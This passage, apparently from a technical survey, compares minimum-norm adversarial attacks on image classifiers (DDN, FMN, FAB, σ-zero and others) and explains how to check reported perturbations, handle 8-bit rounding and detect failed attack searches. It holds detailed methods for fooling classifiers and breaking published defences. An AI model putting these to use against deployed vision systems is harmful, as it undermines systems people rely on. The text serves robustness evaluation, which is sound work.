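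Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a distilled network with random targets and counted an example as transferred only if the second model predicted its target class. The norms below are averages over the examples that transferred.

| κ | Carlini–Wagner: transferred | ℓ2 norm | EAD: transferred | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 2.00 | 8.4% | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
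| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

Perturbations have to be larger to transfer to a second model. At κ = 40, those that transferred had norms about 2.5 times the average of 1.97 that Carlini–Wagner needed to fool the first model alone. EAD's advantage appears only at high κ, where its ℓ2 norms are close to those of Carlini–Wagner.

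Both attacks transfer less once κ becomes too large. Chen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser then fails to find a solution. The box constraint alone can cause this. In the two-coordinate example, the lowest margin in the box is −1.5, at δ = (0.5, 0.5), so no perturbation satisfies κ = 2. An implementation that accepts only perturbations whose margin reaches −κ would return nothing, although many successful perturbations exist. Whether a given κ can be reached also depends on the scale of the logits, so κ = 20 can be easy to reach on one model and impossible on another.

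Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked a harder target, a digit classifier adversarially trained with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They made each example against three undefended networks at once. With random targets and κ set to 10, 30, 50 and 70, transfer rates were 1.1%, 69.4%, 92.9% and 34.8% for Carlini–Wagner, and 27.4%, 85.8%, 98.5% and 67.2% for EAD with β = 0.01. The fall at κ = 70 seems to come from having to satisfy all three networks, because examples made against a single network transferred best at that value. Untargeted transfer did not fall noticeably and stayed at 99% or above for both attacks.

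These perturbations were large. EAD's averaged 5.18 in ℓ2 at κ = 30 and 7.71 at κ = 50, with at least one pixel changed by almost its full range. Both averages exceed 3.03, the distance between the closest two MNIST digits from different classes, so the size of the perturbation no longer guarantees that the original label is still right. Sharma and Chen argue from sample images that the visual distortion is minimal, but they did not ask other people to judge it. The largest pixel changes also far exceed the budget of 0.3 that the model was trained to withstand, so the high transfer rates do not contradict its measured robustness at 0.3. When Sharma and Chen tried to extend the defence by training with a budget of 0.4, accuracy on unperturbed digits fell to 11%, about the level of guessing.

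## Adjusting the norm constraint during the attack

A penalty attack needs a suitable weight c for each image, and most of its computation goes into finding one. An attacker can avoid that search by dropping the penalty and limiting the norm directly, as PGD does, but with a limit ε that changes during the run. The attack lowers ε whenever the model misclassifies the current input and raises it otherwise. The perturbed input soon moves back and forth across the decision boundary, and the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found.

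The attacks below change ε after every gradient step, so one run gives a result similar to running PGD to the end several times, with a smaller or larger budget each time.

### DDN

Rony and colleagues call their attack decoupled direction and norm, or DDN, because the gradient sets only the direction of the perturbation and the predicted label sets its length. It works only in ℓ2. Each iteration has four parts:

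1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current input, scale it to length α and add it to δ. A targeted attack subtracts it instead.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the model misclassified the current input, and by 1 + γ if it did not.
3. Rescale δ so that its length is exactly ε.
4. Clip the changed image to the box and round it to 256 intensity levels.

Each iteration uses two queries, as in PGD. Scaling the gradient to a fixed length avoids the step-size problem that cross-entropy causes in penalty attacks. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve, so early steps can change the direction a lot, while later ones only refine it.

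In the two-coordinate example, every gradient step points along (0.6, 0.8), so only the perturbation's length changes. With γ = 0.05, a starting ε of 0.5 and no rounding, the first iteration raises ε to 0.525 because the model classifies the original input correctly. This perturbation succeeds, and so do the next five, each 5% smaller than the last, which bring the norm down to 0.406. The next reduction, to 0.386, fails, so the attack raises the norm to 0.405 and succeeds again. Successes and failures then alternate. Each pair multiplies the norm by 0.95 × 1.05 = 1 − γ² = 0.9975, so each success is 0.25% smaller than the one before.

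By iteration 18 the norm is 0.4002, almost the minimum of 0.4. Two iterations later the norm is 0.399 and the perturbation fails. The next successful perturbation has a norm of 0.419, but this does no harm because the attack has stored the smaller successful perturbation.

Rony and colleagues chose γ = 0.05 so that the attack could reach the smallest possible perturbation within 100 iterations. In an 8-bit image, that perturbation changes one intensity by one level, and any norm below 1.5/255 can round to it. Shrinking the norm from 1 to 1.5/255 in 100 iterations requires a γ of about 0.05. A longer run could use a smaller γ to adjust the norm in finer steps, but they kept the same value for 300 and 1,000 iterations.

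They compared DDN with the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using untargeted attacks:

| Attack | Success | Mean ℓ2 norm | Median ℓ2 norm | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 values of c, up to 10,000 iterations each | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 35.5 hours |
| Carlini–Wagner, one fixed c, up to 100 iterations | 100% | 0.986 | 0.959 | 4.8 minutes |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 9.9 minutes |
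| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1.6 hours |

The full Carlini–Wagner attack computed 21,309 gradients on average, while the shorter DDN run computed 100, which accounts for almost all of the difference in time. With a similar number of iterations, Carlini–Wagner produced perturbations more than twice as large as DDN's.

The evidence that DDN finds smaller perturbations than a full Carlini–Wagner run is weaker. Carlini and Wagner reported an average perturbation size of 0.32 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, which is lower than any mean in the table but was measured on different images. In tests by Rony and colleagues on handwritten digits, the Carlini–Wagner attack also did slightly better, with a mean of 1.396 against 1.424 for DDN with 1,000 iterations.

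Neither attack reliably finds the smallest adversarial perturbation on a robust model. On the digit classifier that Madry and colleagues adversarially trained, the mean norm was 1.84 for DDN and 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner. Taking the smallest perturbation that either attack or DeepFool found for each image lowered the mean to 1.69, so DDN must have missed smaller perturbations on many of the images.

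DDN is also fast enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on DDN examples with norms of at most 1. Its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 67.6%, compared with 56.1% for Madry and colleagues' classifier. The comparison favours DDN because Madry and colleagues trained their classifier against ℓ∞ perturbations rather than ℓ2 ones.

### FMN

DDN's third step rescales every perturbation to length ε, even one already within the limit, which hinders the search for a good direction in sparse norms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) replaces this rescaling with an ordinary projection, which leaves perturbations within the limit unchanged. The resulting attack, FMN, covers ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its ℓ1 version is the FMN-L1 attack used in the experiments with capped perturbations.

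FMN also needs no starting value for ε. Until its first success, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the margin and its gradient, and sets

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖_q,

where q is the dual of p. This is the linear-classifier formula applied at the current point, so in the two-coordinate example it gives the exact minimum at once.

FMN can have the correct limit and still produce the wrong perturbation. Suppose it takes steps of length 1 in the ℓ1 case. The first step reaches (0.6, 0.8), and projection onto the limit of 0.5 gives (0.15, 0.35). The best perturbation of that size is (0, 0.5), which changes only the second coordinate. Because FMN's perturbation also changes the first, the margin is still 0.15. FMN then raises the limit by 0.15/4, to 0.5375. The second step and projection give (0.069, 0.469), where the margin is −0.08 and the attack succeeds for the first time.

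On a linear model in ℓ2, the first step lands exactly on the boundary. The margin there is zero, so the formula adds nothing to ε and the attack stays where it is. Landing exactly on a curved boundary is unlikely, but anyone who tests an implementation on a linear model should expect this.

After the first success, FMN multiplies ε by 1 + γ when the current perturbation fails. When the perturbation succeeds, FMN sets ε to the lower of (1 − γ)ε and the smallest successful norm so far. Pintor and colleagues start γ at 0.05 or 0.3 and reduce it to 0.0001 along a cosine curve. By the end of the run, ε changes by 0.01% per iteration instead of DDN's 5%, so the oscillation around the boundary shrinks.

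Two smaller differences from DDN are that FMN uses the logit difference as its loss instead of cross-entropy, and that it can start from an input the model already misclassifies, such as an image of another class. In that case, a ten-step binary search on the line between that image and the original finds a point near the boundary, and the attack continues from there.

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on four digit classifiers and three CIFAR-10 classifiers, six of them robust, with 1,000 images and about 1,000 forward passes per run. On many models, FMN came within 10% of its final result after 10 to 30 passes. Each iteration needs two queries and a projection. In ℓ2, an FMN iteration took about 3% longer than a DDN iteration on the CIFAR-10 classifier of Madry and colleagues. FMN also found perturbations that earlier tests had missed, lowering the robust accuracy of the DDN-trained CIFAR-10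 classifier to 65.5% at a budget of 0.5.

A minimum-norm attack such as FMN can match or beat a fixed-budget attack such as ordinary PGD when both are held to the same budget. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18, FMN succeeded on 38.4% of images at an ℓ1 budget of 1, while PGD succeeded on 31.4%. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, the rates were 65.8% and 61.7%. On VGG-16, also an undefended ImageNet model, the two attacks tied in ℓ∞.

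FMN did worse on a digit classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 94.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Even with settings chosen separately for each image, its median ℓ2 perturbation was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images are the cause. A flat region would also make the distance estimate far too large to guide the first steps, because the estimate comes from dividing the margin by a very small gradient.

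### Tuning FMN for each model

FMN uses a fixed loss, plain gradient descent and a cosine step-size schedule, but other choices may suit a particular model better. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) makes these three parts interchangeable and automatically searches for the best combination. It covers only ℓ∞, the norm in which FMN had the most difficulty.

They tried 12 combinations of three losses and four step methods. The losses were cross-entropy, the logit difference, and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). DLR divides the logit difference by another difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves it unchanged. The step methods were gradient descent with one of two schedules, Adam, and AdaMax. Adam and AdaMax adapt their own step sizes.

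For each combination, Mura and colleagues ran the attack 32 times with different settings, such as the learning rate and momentum. The settings for the first eight runs were spread over the permitted ranges. A regression model then predicted the median perturbation for untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and they used both to choose settings for the remaining 24 runs. They dropped FMN's distance estimate because it would need an extra backward pass with a different loss. In preliminary tests, the estimate had sped up the first steps but hardly changed the result.

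Tuning made FMN more effective. On nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the combination that ranked first during tuning lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with standard FMN. On three robust ImageNet classifiers at 4/255, the reduction was 1.9 to 2.6 points. Gradient descent with the DLR loss and the cosine schedule ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models. This combination differs from standard FMN mainly in the loss.

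HO-FMN's gain over APGD, the form of PGD that adapts its own step size, is less certain. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN did better on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but this compares whichever of three tuned combinations did best on the test images with the better of two APGD versions. The combination ranked first in tuning gave lower robust accuracy than APGD on four models, the same on one and higher on four. Most of these differences were below one percentage point, or ten of the 1,000 test images. On ImageNet, the first-ranked combination beat APGD on all three models.

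Tuning one combination took 263 seconds for attacks on batches of 128 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack. If the others take as long, tuning all 12 takes about 53 minutes, and the tester has to repeat the tuning for every new model. After tuning, a run on one batch took about 5 seconds. APGD took 18 to 20 seconds for a five-step binary search over ε, and its median perturbation was almost the same, at 0.054 compared with 0.053.

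### Following the decision boundary

DDN and FMN cross the boundary repeatedly as a side effect of changing ε. Other attacks estimate where the boundary lies and move along it towards the original input. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduces one such attack, boundary projection, which aims to reach the boundary quickly and then reduce the distortion while staying on it.

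Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, built theirs, called FAB, on DeepFool's linear approximation. Nothing in DeepFool draws the search back towards the original input, and FAB adds a pull in that direction. An iteration of FAB does the following:

1. Approximate the model as linear at the current input and find the wrong class with the nearest boundary.
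2. Find the point on that boundary nearest to the current input and the point nearest to the original, both within the box.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, going slightly past the boundary. The second point gets more weight when the current input is far from the boundary, up to a limit of 10% on small images.
4. If the model misclassifies the result, store it if it is the closest so far, then go 10% of the way back towards the original.

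After the last iteration, three more forward passes search for the boundary on the line between the best result and the original.

The benefit is visible on the curved margin 0.2 − r − 5r², where DeepFool overshot the boundary at r = 0.124 and stopped at 0.2. FAB's first iteration goes to 0.21, 5% past DeepFool's point, and then back to 0.189. The slope is steeper there, and the new linear estimate puts the boundary at 0.131. The second iteration ends at 0.129, 4% above the minimum.

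FAB works for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and has no step size to tune. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass must compute a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of time and memory on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore offer a version that targets one class at a time, starting with the highest-scoring wrong class. Any misclassification found along the way counts as a success.

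Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change FAB's result, because each distance is a ratio of a logit difference to its gradient. Croce and Hein show why this matters with a published CIFAR-10 defence whose claimed robust accuracy was 31.4% at 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy measured it at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, lowered PGD's figure to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB measured 0.3% on the original model without any adjustment.

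In their wider tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they averaged robust accuracy over six models and five budgets. With 100 starts each, FAB and PGD averaged 45.5% and 46.1% in ℓ∞, 35.6% and 44.9% in ℓ2, and 29.5% and 49.5% in ℓ1. FAB did badly for one model and budget in ℓ∞, where it left robust accuracy 17 points higher than the best attack did. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was better by 1.5 points in ℓ2 and 0.9 points in ℓ∞, and FAB was better in ℓ1.

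As Pintor and colleagues describe it, the Brendel–Bethge attack, also from 2019, starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, finds the decision boundary with a ten-step binary search, and then moves along it. At each step, it computes the update that most reduces the perturbation while staying on the estimated boundary and within a radius ρ of the current point.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the attack starts from the corner of the box, δ = (0.5, 0.5). The binary search leads to (2/7, 2/7), which has an ℓ2 norm of 0.404. The smallest perturbation, (0.24, 0.32), lies 0.057 away along the boundary. The attack reaches it in one step with ρ = 0.1 and in six steps with ρ = 0.01.

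The attack covers all four norms, but each step takes a lot of computation because it involves solving a separate optimisation problem. Its success also depends on the starting point. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ℓ0 version with its default start succeeded on only 14.7% of images for one robust CIFAR-10 classifier, because many runs failed to find a starting point and ended early. When the attack started from images that the model already misclassified, it succeeded on every image.

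Both boundary attacks can also be sensitive to their settings. Pintor and colleagues measured this in two ways, choosing the best settings for each image separately and choosing one setting for all images. The effect was extreme for ℓ1 attacks on the digit classifier of Madry and colleagues:

| Attack | Median ℓ1 norm, settings chosen per image | Median ℓ1 norm, one setting for all |
|---|---|---|
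| FAB | 3.08 | 225.7 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 5.81 | 49.8 |
| FMN | 2.95 | 4.18 |

A tester who ran FAB with one setting would have overestimated the smallest perturbation more than seventyfold. Croce and Hein reported that FAB was extremely effective in ℓ1 on an ℓ∞-trained digit model, but they used 100 random starts, while Pintor and colleagues used three. Restarts therefore seem to matter a great deal for FAB on such models.

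### Updating the penalty weight during the run

Augmented Lagrangian attacks, such as ALMA from 2020, keep a penalty but adjust its weight as they go, so they need no outer search over c. In a standard form of the method, the attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + max(μ + ρL(δ), 0)² / (2ρ),

where μ is the multiplier, which plays the part of c, and ρ controls how fast it changes. The attack regularly replaces μ with max(μ + ρL, 0). The multiplier therefore grows while the margin L is positive and shrinks once the margin is negative. This resembles DDN's rule, applied to the weight instead of the norm.

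In the two-coordinate example with ρ = 1, we start with μ = 0 and solve the problem exactly before each update. The first solution has a norm of 0.370 and a margin of 0.148, so μ becomes 0.148. The second has a norm of 0.398 and raises μ to 0.159. The third has a norm of 0.3998. The multiplier is approaching 0.16, the smallest c that reached the boundary in the Carlini–Wagner attack, and has come close in three rounds without any trial values.

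All three perturbations still fall just short of the boundary, so an attack of this kind has to aim for a slightly negative margin and store the successful perturbations it finds. On a neural network, solving each round exactly would take too long. Taking one gradient step between updates uses two queries, as does an iteration of DDN. A large ρ can then make μ swing widely, while a small one makes it adjust slowly.

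The size of δ appears only in the loss, so the attacker can replace the ℓ2 norm with any distance that has a usable gradient, including a perceptual one such as LPIPS. Projection-based attacks don't allow this because there is no simple formula for the nearest image within a given LPIPS distance, or even within a given ℓp distance when p is 1.5.

General solvers for constrained optimisation are another option for such distances. One of them, PyGRANSO, takes an objective and a list of constraints and requires only their values and gradients, so the tester doesn't have to derive a projection. The tester can use it either to minimise the margin within a distance limit or to minimise the distance subject to a wrong label.

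The box constraint is an obstacle, because it sets a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. For a 224×224 colour image, that makes 301,056 separate constraints, and the work per step grows with their number. Constraint folding combines them into one. If vᵢ is the amount by which the i-th constraint is violated, and zero if it holds, the single condition

√(v₁² + v₂² + …) ≤ 0

holds exactly when all the original constraints do. An image with one intensity at 1.03 and another at −0.04, for example, has a folded violation of 0.05. A solver normally stops once the violation is below a small tolerance, so the tester still has to clip the final image and check its label again. General solvers also do more work per step than PGD, which makes them hard to justify for a norm with a simple projection.

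### σ-zero and the number of changed coordinates

Because the ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, FMN relies on the ℓ0 projection to limit the number of changed coordinates. The attack of Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero, replaces the count with a smooth approximation,

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged coordinate adds 0 to the sum, and a large change adds almost 1. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996, one of 0.1 adds 0.91 and one of 0.01 adds 0.09. The curve is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and nearly flat for large ones, so reducing the sum mainly removes small changes and leaves the large ones.

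The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of coordinates d, plus a misclassification term. That term is the margin plus 1 while the model classifies the input correctly, and zero otherwise. Each gradient is rescaled so that its largest component is 1. While the input is classified correctly, the margin usually dominates the gradient, because dividing by d makes the sparsity term small. When the input is misclassified, only the sparsity term has a gradient, and the rescaling makes its step full-sized. The attack therefore alternates between seeking misclassification and reducing the sparsity term, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a weight to balance them.

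The smooth count leaves many tiny changes that the true ℓ0 norm counts in full, so σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises after a success and falls after a failure, by at most 0.01 each time and by less as the run goes on. These adjustments go in the opposite direction to those of ε because a higher threshold makes the perturbation sparser.

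The threshold is essential. On one robust CIFAR-10 classifier, the full attack changed a median of 32 coordinates, while versions without the threshold changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072. Adjusting the threshold during the run mattered much less, since the version that kept it fixed also changed a median of 32.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other ℓ0 attacks at 1,000 iterations, or about 2,000 queries. The table gives the median number of changed coordinates and, in brackets, the mean time per image in seconds. The Brendel–Bethge runs started from images that the model already misclassified.

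| Model | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 11 (0.7) | 16 (4.7) | 26 (0.6) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 32 (0.4) | 34 (5.3) | 52 (0.2) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, undefended | 5 (1.2) | 7 (232) | 12 (0.7) |
| ImageNet, most robust of four models | 23 (5.7) | 31 (178) | 58 (4.3) |

All three attacks succeeded on every image, so the medians are comparable. Brendel–Bethge finds perturbations close in size to σ-zero's but takes up to 200 times as long on ImageNet. FMN is slightly faster than σ-zero but changes about twice as many coordinates.

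σ-zero also did well against fixed-budget ℓ0 attacks. With a limit of 100 coordinates on the undefended ResNet-18, it succeeded on 99.7% of images, and the best of three competitors on 95.4%. The exception was a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ℓ1 attacks, where a sparse version of PGD had a slightly higher success rate, 84.6% against 82.7% at a limit of 50 coordinates.

Part of σ-zero's lead over FMN comes from the settings. Cinà and colleagues ran the competing attacks with their default settings, and σ-zero with one configuration throughout. Pintor and colleagues had attacked the same ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier with FMN, on 1,000 images instead of the full test set. FMN changed a median of 17 coordinates when they used one setting for all images, and 11, the same as σ-zero, when they kept the best of several runs for each image. FMN can apparently find equally sparse perturbations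 on that model, but it needs several runs per image.

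## Checking that a reported perturbation is valid

An attack can return a wrong image or a wrong norm without any error message. A tester should therefore recompute the norm on the original pixel scale, check that the image satisfies the box constraint and confirm that the attack returned its best result. The tester should then save the image, reload it and classify it again. If the attack found no adversarial image, the tester also has to find out whether the model resisted the attack or the search malfunctioned.

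### Units and the valid range

Many networks take intensities on a scale other than 0 to 1. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) mentions networks that use the ranges −1 to 1 and −3 to 3, and preprocessing that rescales each colour by its own mean and standard deviation. Rescaling changes the units of every norm except ℓ0. If the preprocessing divides intensities by 0.25, a norm measured on the rescaled values is four times too large, and a budget of 8/255 applied to them allows a change of only 2/255 in the image. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is.

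To catch errors in the reported norm, the tester undoes the preprocessing, subtracts the original image and computes the norm again. A constant ratio between the reported and recomputed norms across images suggests a difference in scale. If the reported figure equals the square of the recomputed norm, it is probably a squared norm. This mistake is easy to make with Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, because the variable current_L2 in its Carlini–Wagner code holds the sum of squares, so a value of 0.16 means a norm of 0.4.

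The tester then looks for intensities below 0 or above 1. An intensity of 1.03 corresponds to 262.65 on the 8-bit scale. Software that clips it stores 255, which removes part of the perturbation. Software that drops the fraction and keeps only the lowest eight bits stores 6, which is nearly black.

The box and budget checks both need a small tolerance, because 32-bit arithmetic stores numbers just below 1 with an error of up to 3 × 10⁻⁸. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ per coordinate is well above this error and about 2,000 times smaller than half an 8-bit step. In the ℓ1 norm, the errors can add up to 0.0045 over the 150,528 coordinates of a 224×224 colour image, so the tolerance for the total has to be larger.

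### The best perturbation or the last one

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks that run one after another, instead returned the original image if it found no adversarial example. This misleads a tester who tries the returned images on a second model, because an image that failed against the first might have fooled the second.

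The error is visible when the final label is correct but the label at some earlier step was wrong. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of two published defences, they found the error on 23% of the images for one and 33% for the other.

The remedy is a wrapper that records every input the attack tries and keeps the best. For a fixed-budget attack, the best is the misclassified input with the lowest loss, and for a minimum-norm attack it is the misclassified input with the smallest perturbation norm. The wrapper should also check that each input satisfies the budget and box constraints before storing it, since some attacks violate them during the search. AttackBench puts such a wrapper around the model, so the attack's code doesn't need to change.

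### Saving the image and loading it again

The tester next saves the changed image to a lossless file, such as a PNG, and loads it through the same code that handles ordinary images. If the model misclassifies the reloaded image, this confirms the attack, and the tester should report the norm computed from the file. If the model makes random choices when it classifies, one wrong label may be due to chance, so the tester should classify the file many times.

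As a control, the unperturbed image should also be saved and reloaded. If its label changes, the fault is in the saving or loading, for example swapped colour channels or a second resizing. If the unperturbed image keeps its label but the adversarial image reverts to the correct label, the cause is usually rounding.

### Rounding to 256 levels

An 8-bit image stores intensities in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. If the original is an 8-bit image, rounding the perturbed image to the nearest level erases every change smaller than half a step. Rounding also increases a change of 0.6 of a step to a full step, so the norm of the perturbation can rise or fall.

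Rounding affects the smallest perturbations most, partly because their individual changes are so small. If a perturbation with Carlini and Wagner's average ℓ2 norm of 0.32 on ImageNet were spread evenly over 268,203 coordinates, each change would be 0.16 of the step between adjacent pixel values, and rounding would erase all of them. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of their larger changes survive.

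Small perturbations also move the image only slightly past the decision boundary, so rounding can undo them. In the two-coordinate example, DeepFool's perturbation of (0.245, 0.326) succeeds before rounding. If the image can store only multiples of 0.1, the perturbation is rounded to (0.2, 0.3) and the attack fails. A fixed-budget attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 finds (0.3, 0.4), which rounding doesn't change.

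| Method | Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | (0.245, 0.326) | 0.408 | −0.04 |
| Nearest level | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.361 | 0.20 |
| Rounding along the gradient | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.500 | −0.50 |
| Best point on the grid | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.424 | −0.10 |

Carlini and Wagner solve the problem with continuous intensities, then round the result to an 8-bit image. If rounding breaks the attack, they search nearby 8-bit images, changing one pixel value at a time. They say that rounding slightly degrades the result and that this search never failed. In the example, changing one value is enough, giving either (0.3, 0.3) or (0.2, 0.4). Their success rates include the effect of rounding. They add that earlier work could mostly ignore the issue because rounding rarely affects FGSM with a budget of 0.1, which is more than 25 intensity steps.

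Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) are more pessimistic in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, concluding that rounding destroys the perturbation's ability to fool the classifier. This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's success rates, which are for images they had repaired where necessary. In *Stega Glasses*, Bonnet and colleagues write that the problem is worst for very vulnerable networks such as ResNet-18, where the perturbation is so weak that rounding destroys part of it. A tester who rounds without repairing the image may therefore overestimate the robustness of the weakest models.

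Their solution is to choose the direction of rounding for each intensity. With two choices for each of 150,528 coordinates, nobody can try every combination, so they treat the loss as linear near the unrounded image. Each coordinate then takes the whole number ℓ that minimises

cost(ℓ) + λ · (predicted effect on the loss),

where the cost can be the squared change. A binary search looks for the smallest λ that keeps the image misclassified, with a forward pass to check the label at each value.

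In the example, moving the first coordinate from two steps to three adds 5 to the squared length and lowers the margin by 0.3, an increase of 16.7 per unit of margin removed. Moving the second coordinate from three steps to four adds 7 and lowers the margin by 0.4, an increase of 17.5 per unit. As λ rises, the first coordinate therefore moves before the second, and the method finds (0.3, 0.3), the smallest successful perturbation on the grid.

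A simpler rule, from *DMS* (2024), rounds an intensity up if the gradient of the attack's loss is positive and down if it is negative. This needs no search, but it moves every coordinate in the direction that helps the attack, even when that isn't necessary for the attack to succeed. In the example, the rule gives a norm of 0.5. The rounded image stays within an ℓ∞ budget that is a whole number of steps, such as 8/255, but rounding can push an ℓ2 norm past its limit.

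An attack can also work with whole numbers throughout. DDN rounds at every iteration, and Bonnet and colleagues call it a rare example of a powerful attack that produces 8-bit images by itself. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) reports that rounding after every update raised the average ℓ2 norm and the number of queries only slightly. That attack doesn't have white-box access, so the result may not carry over to attacks that take much smaller steps. If every update changes each pixel by less than half a level, rounding undoes it and the attack makes no progress. PGD-Imp avoids this by rounding only a copy of the image. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) avoids fractions by sampling whole-number changes, between −20 and 20 levels in its worked example.

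### When a failed search looks like robustness

A search for an adversarial example can fail on a weak model because the gradient vanishes, as it did for L-BFGS on distilled networks, or because the attack stops after too few steps. Pintor and colleagues sorted such failures into six kinds and gave each an indicator that a program can compute. The last column of the table gives robust accuracy in their tests of published defences, first with the original attack and then with the repaired one. Several of these defences had more than one fault, so the fault listed in their row does not account for the whole drop.

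| Failure | Indicator | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | Replace the faulty component's derivative with that of the identity function, or bypass the component | Defensive distillation: 95% → 1% |
| Noisy gradient | At 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs by at least 10% on average | Average the loss over random changes to the input | k-winners-take-all network: 67% → 9% |
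| Discarded success | An earlier input succeeded but the last one did not | Return the best input | Random image transformations: 32% → 0% |
| Unfinished search | In the last 10 iterations, the best loss still fell by at least 1% of its total range | Use more iterations or larger steps | Ensemble of networks: 48% → 0% |
| Part of the defence ignored | The input fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every component of the defence in the attack | JPEG compression: 74% → 1% |
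| Search stuck in a bad region | The attack fails even with no limit on size | Change the loss | Classifier that rejects suspicious inputs: 75% → 3% |

The tester checks the first two indicators before the attack, on a small sample of images (ten in these tests), because a full run is pointless if the gradient is useless. The next three indicators use the results of the run. If none of the five explains the failure, the tester removes the size limit and attacks a few images again. The perturbed image then only has to stay within the box of allowed pixel values, which contains images of every class, so a working attack should always succeed.

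The ensemble's original evaluation used only 10 steps of PGD, which was too few. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero. The original evaluation of JPEG compression used DeepFool to attack the network without compression, then transferred the images to the network with compression. DeepFool was a poor choice for a transfer attack because its perturbations barely cross the decision boundary.

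These checks are still needed with a stronger attack. On the distilled network, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 99%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to zero. On a defence that detects adversarial inputs, robust accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. A tester who ran only one version would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of the two defences.

No indicator fired for an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or for an adversarially trained one with 48%, so the indicators don't flag every model that resists attack. Pintor and colleagues warn that a different attack might still do better when no indicator fires. They applied APGD to six other robust classifiers, and on every one the attack without a size limit failed on at least two of ten images. This is good evidence that the searches were imperfect, but it doesn't show how far a better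 attack would lower robust accuracy at 8/255.

### How much depends on the code

With its default settings, the Carlini–Wagner attack in Torchattacks can fail to produce adversarial images. It uses a fixed penalty weight, c = 1, and 50 steps. According to the documentation, the library omits the search over c because it takes too long, and the default c does not easily produce adversarial images. The documentation recommends a higher value, "like 1", but that is already the default.

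These defaults fail on the two-coordinate example. The attack optimises the tanh variable w with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, so 50 steps change w by at most about 0.5. Each intensity starts at 0.5 and can therefore move by at most 0.23, which leaves a margin of about 0.4. A run of 100 steps would cross the boundary, since c = 1 is well above the 0.16 that this input requires.

More steps do not help if c is too small. If both logits were ten times smaller, this input would require c = 1.6. With c = 1, the attack would then converge to (0.15, 0.2), short of the boundary.

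The code has three other properties that a tester should know about:

- If the attack fails, it returns the original image. A program that averages the norms of all returned images counts every failure as zero. If 73% of attacks succeed with an average norm of 0.8, the average over all images is 0.58, so a worse attack appears to find smaller perturbations.
- It does not stretch the tanh range as Carlini and Wagner's code does, so an intensity of exactly 0 or 1 can never change. On handwritten digits, the attack can't touch the pure black background.
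- Like Carlini's code, it checks the batch's total loss after every tenth of the run. It stops for all the images if the total has risen, even if some have not yet succeeded.

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested five libraries' versions of the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers, with up to 2,000 queries per image and no limit on the perturbation's size. In the table, AdvLib stands for Adversarial Library.

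| Library | Success, undefended model | Success, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 100% | 100% |
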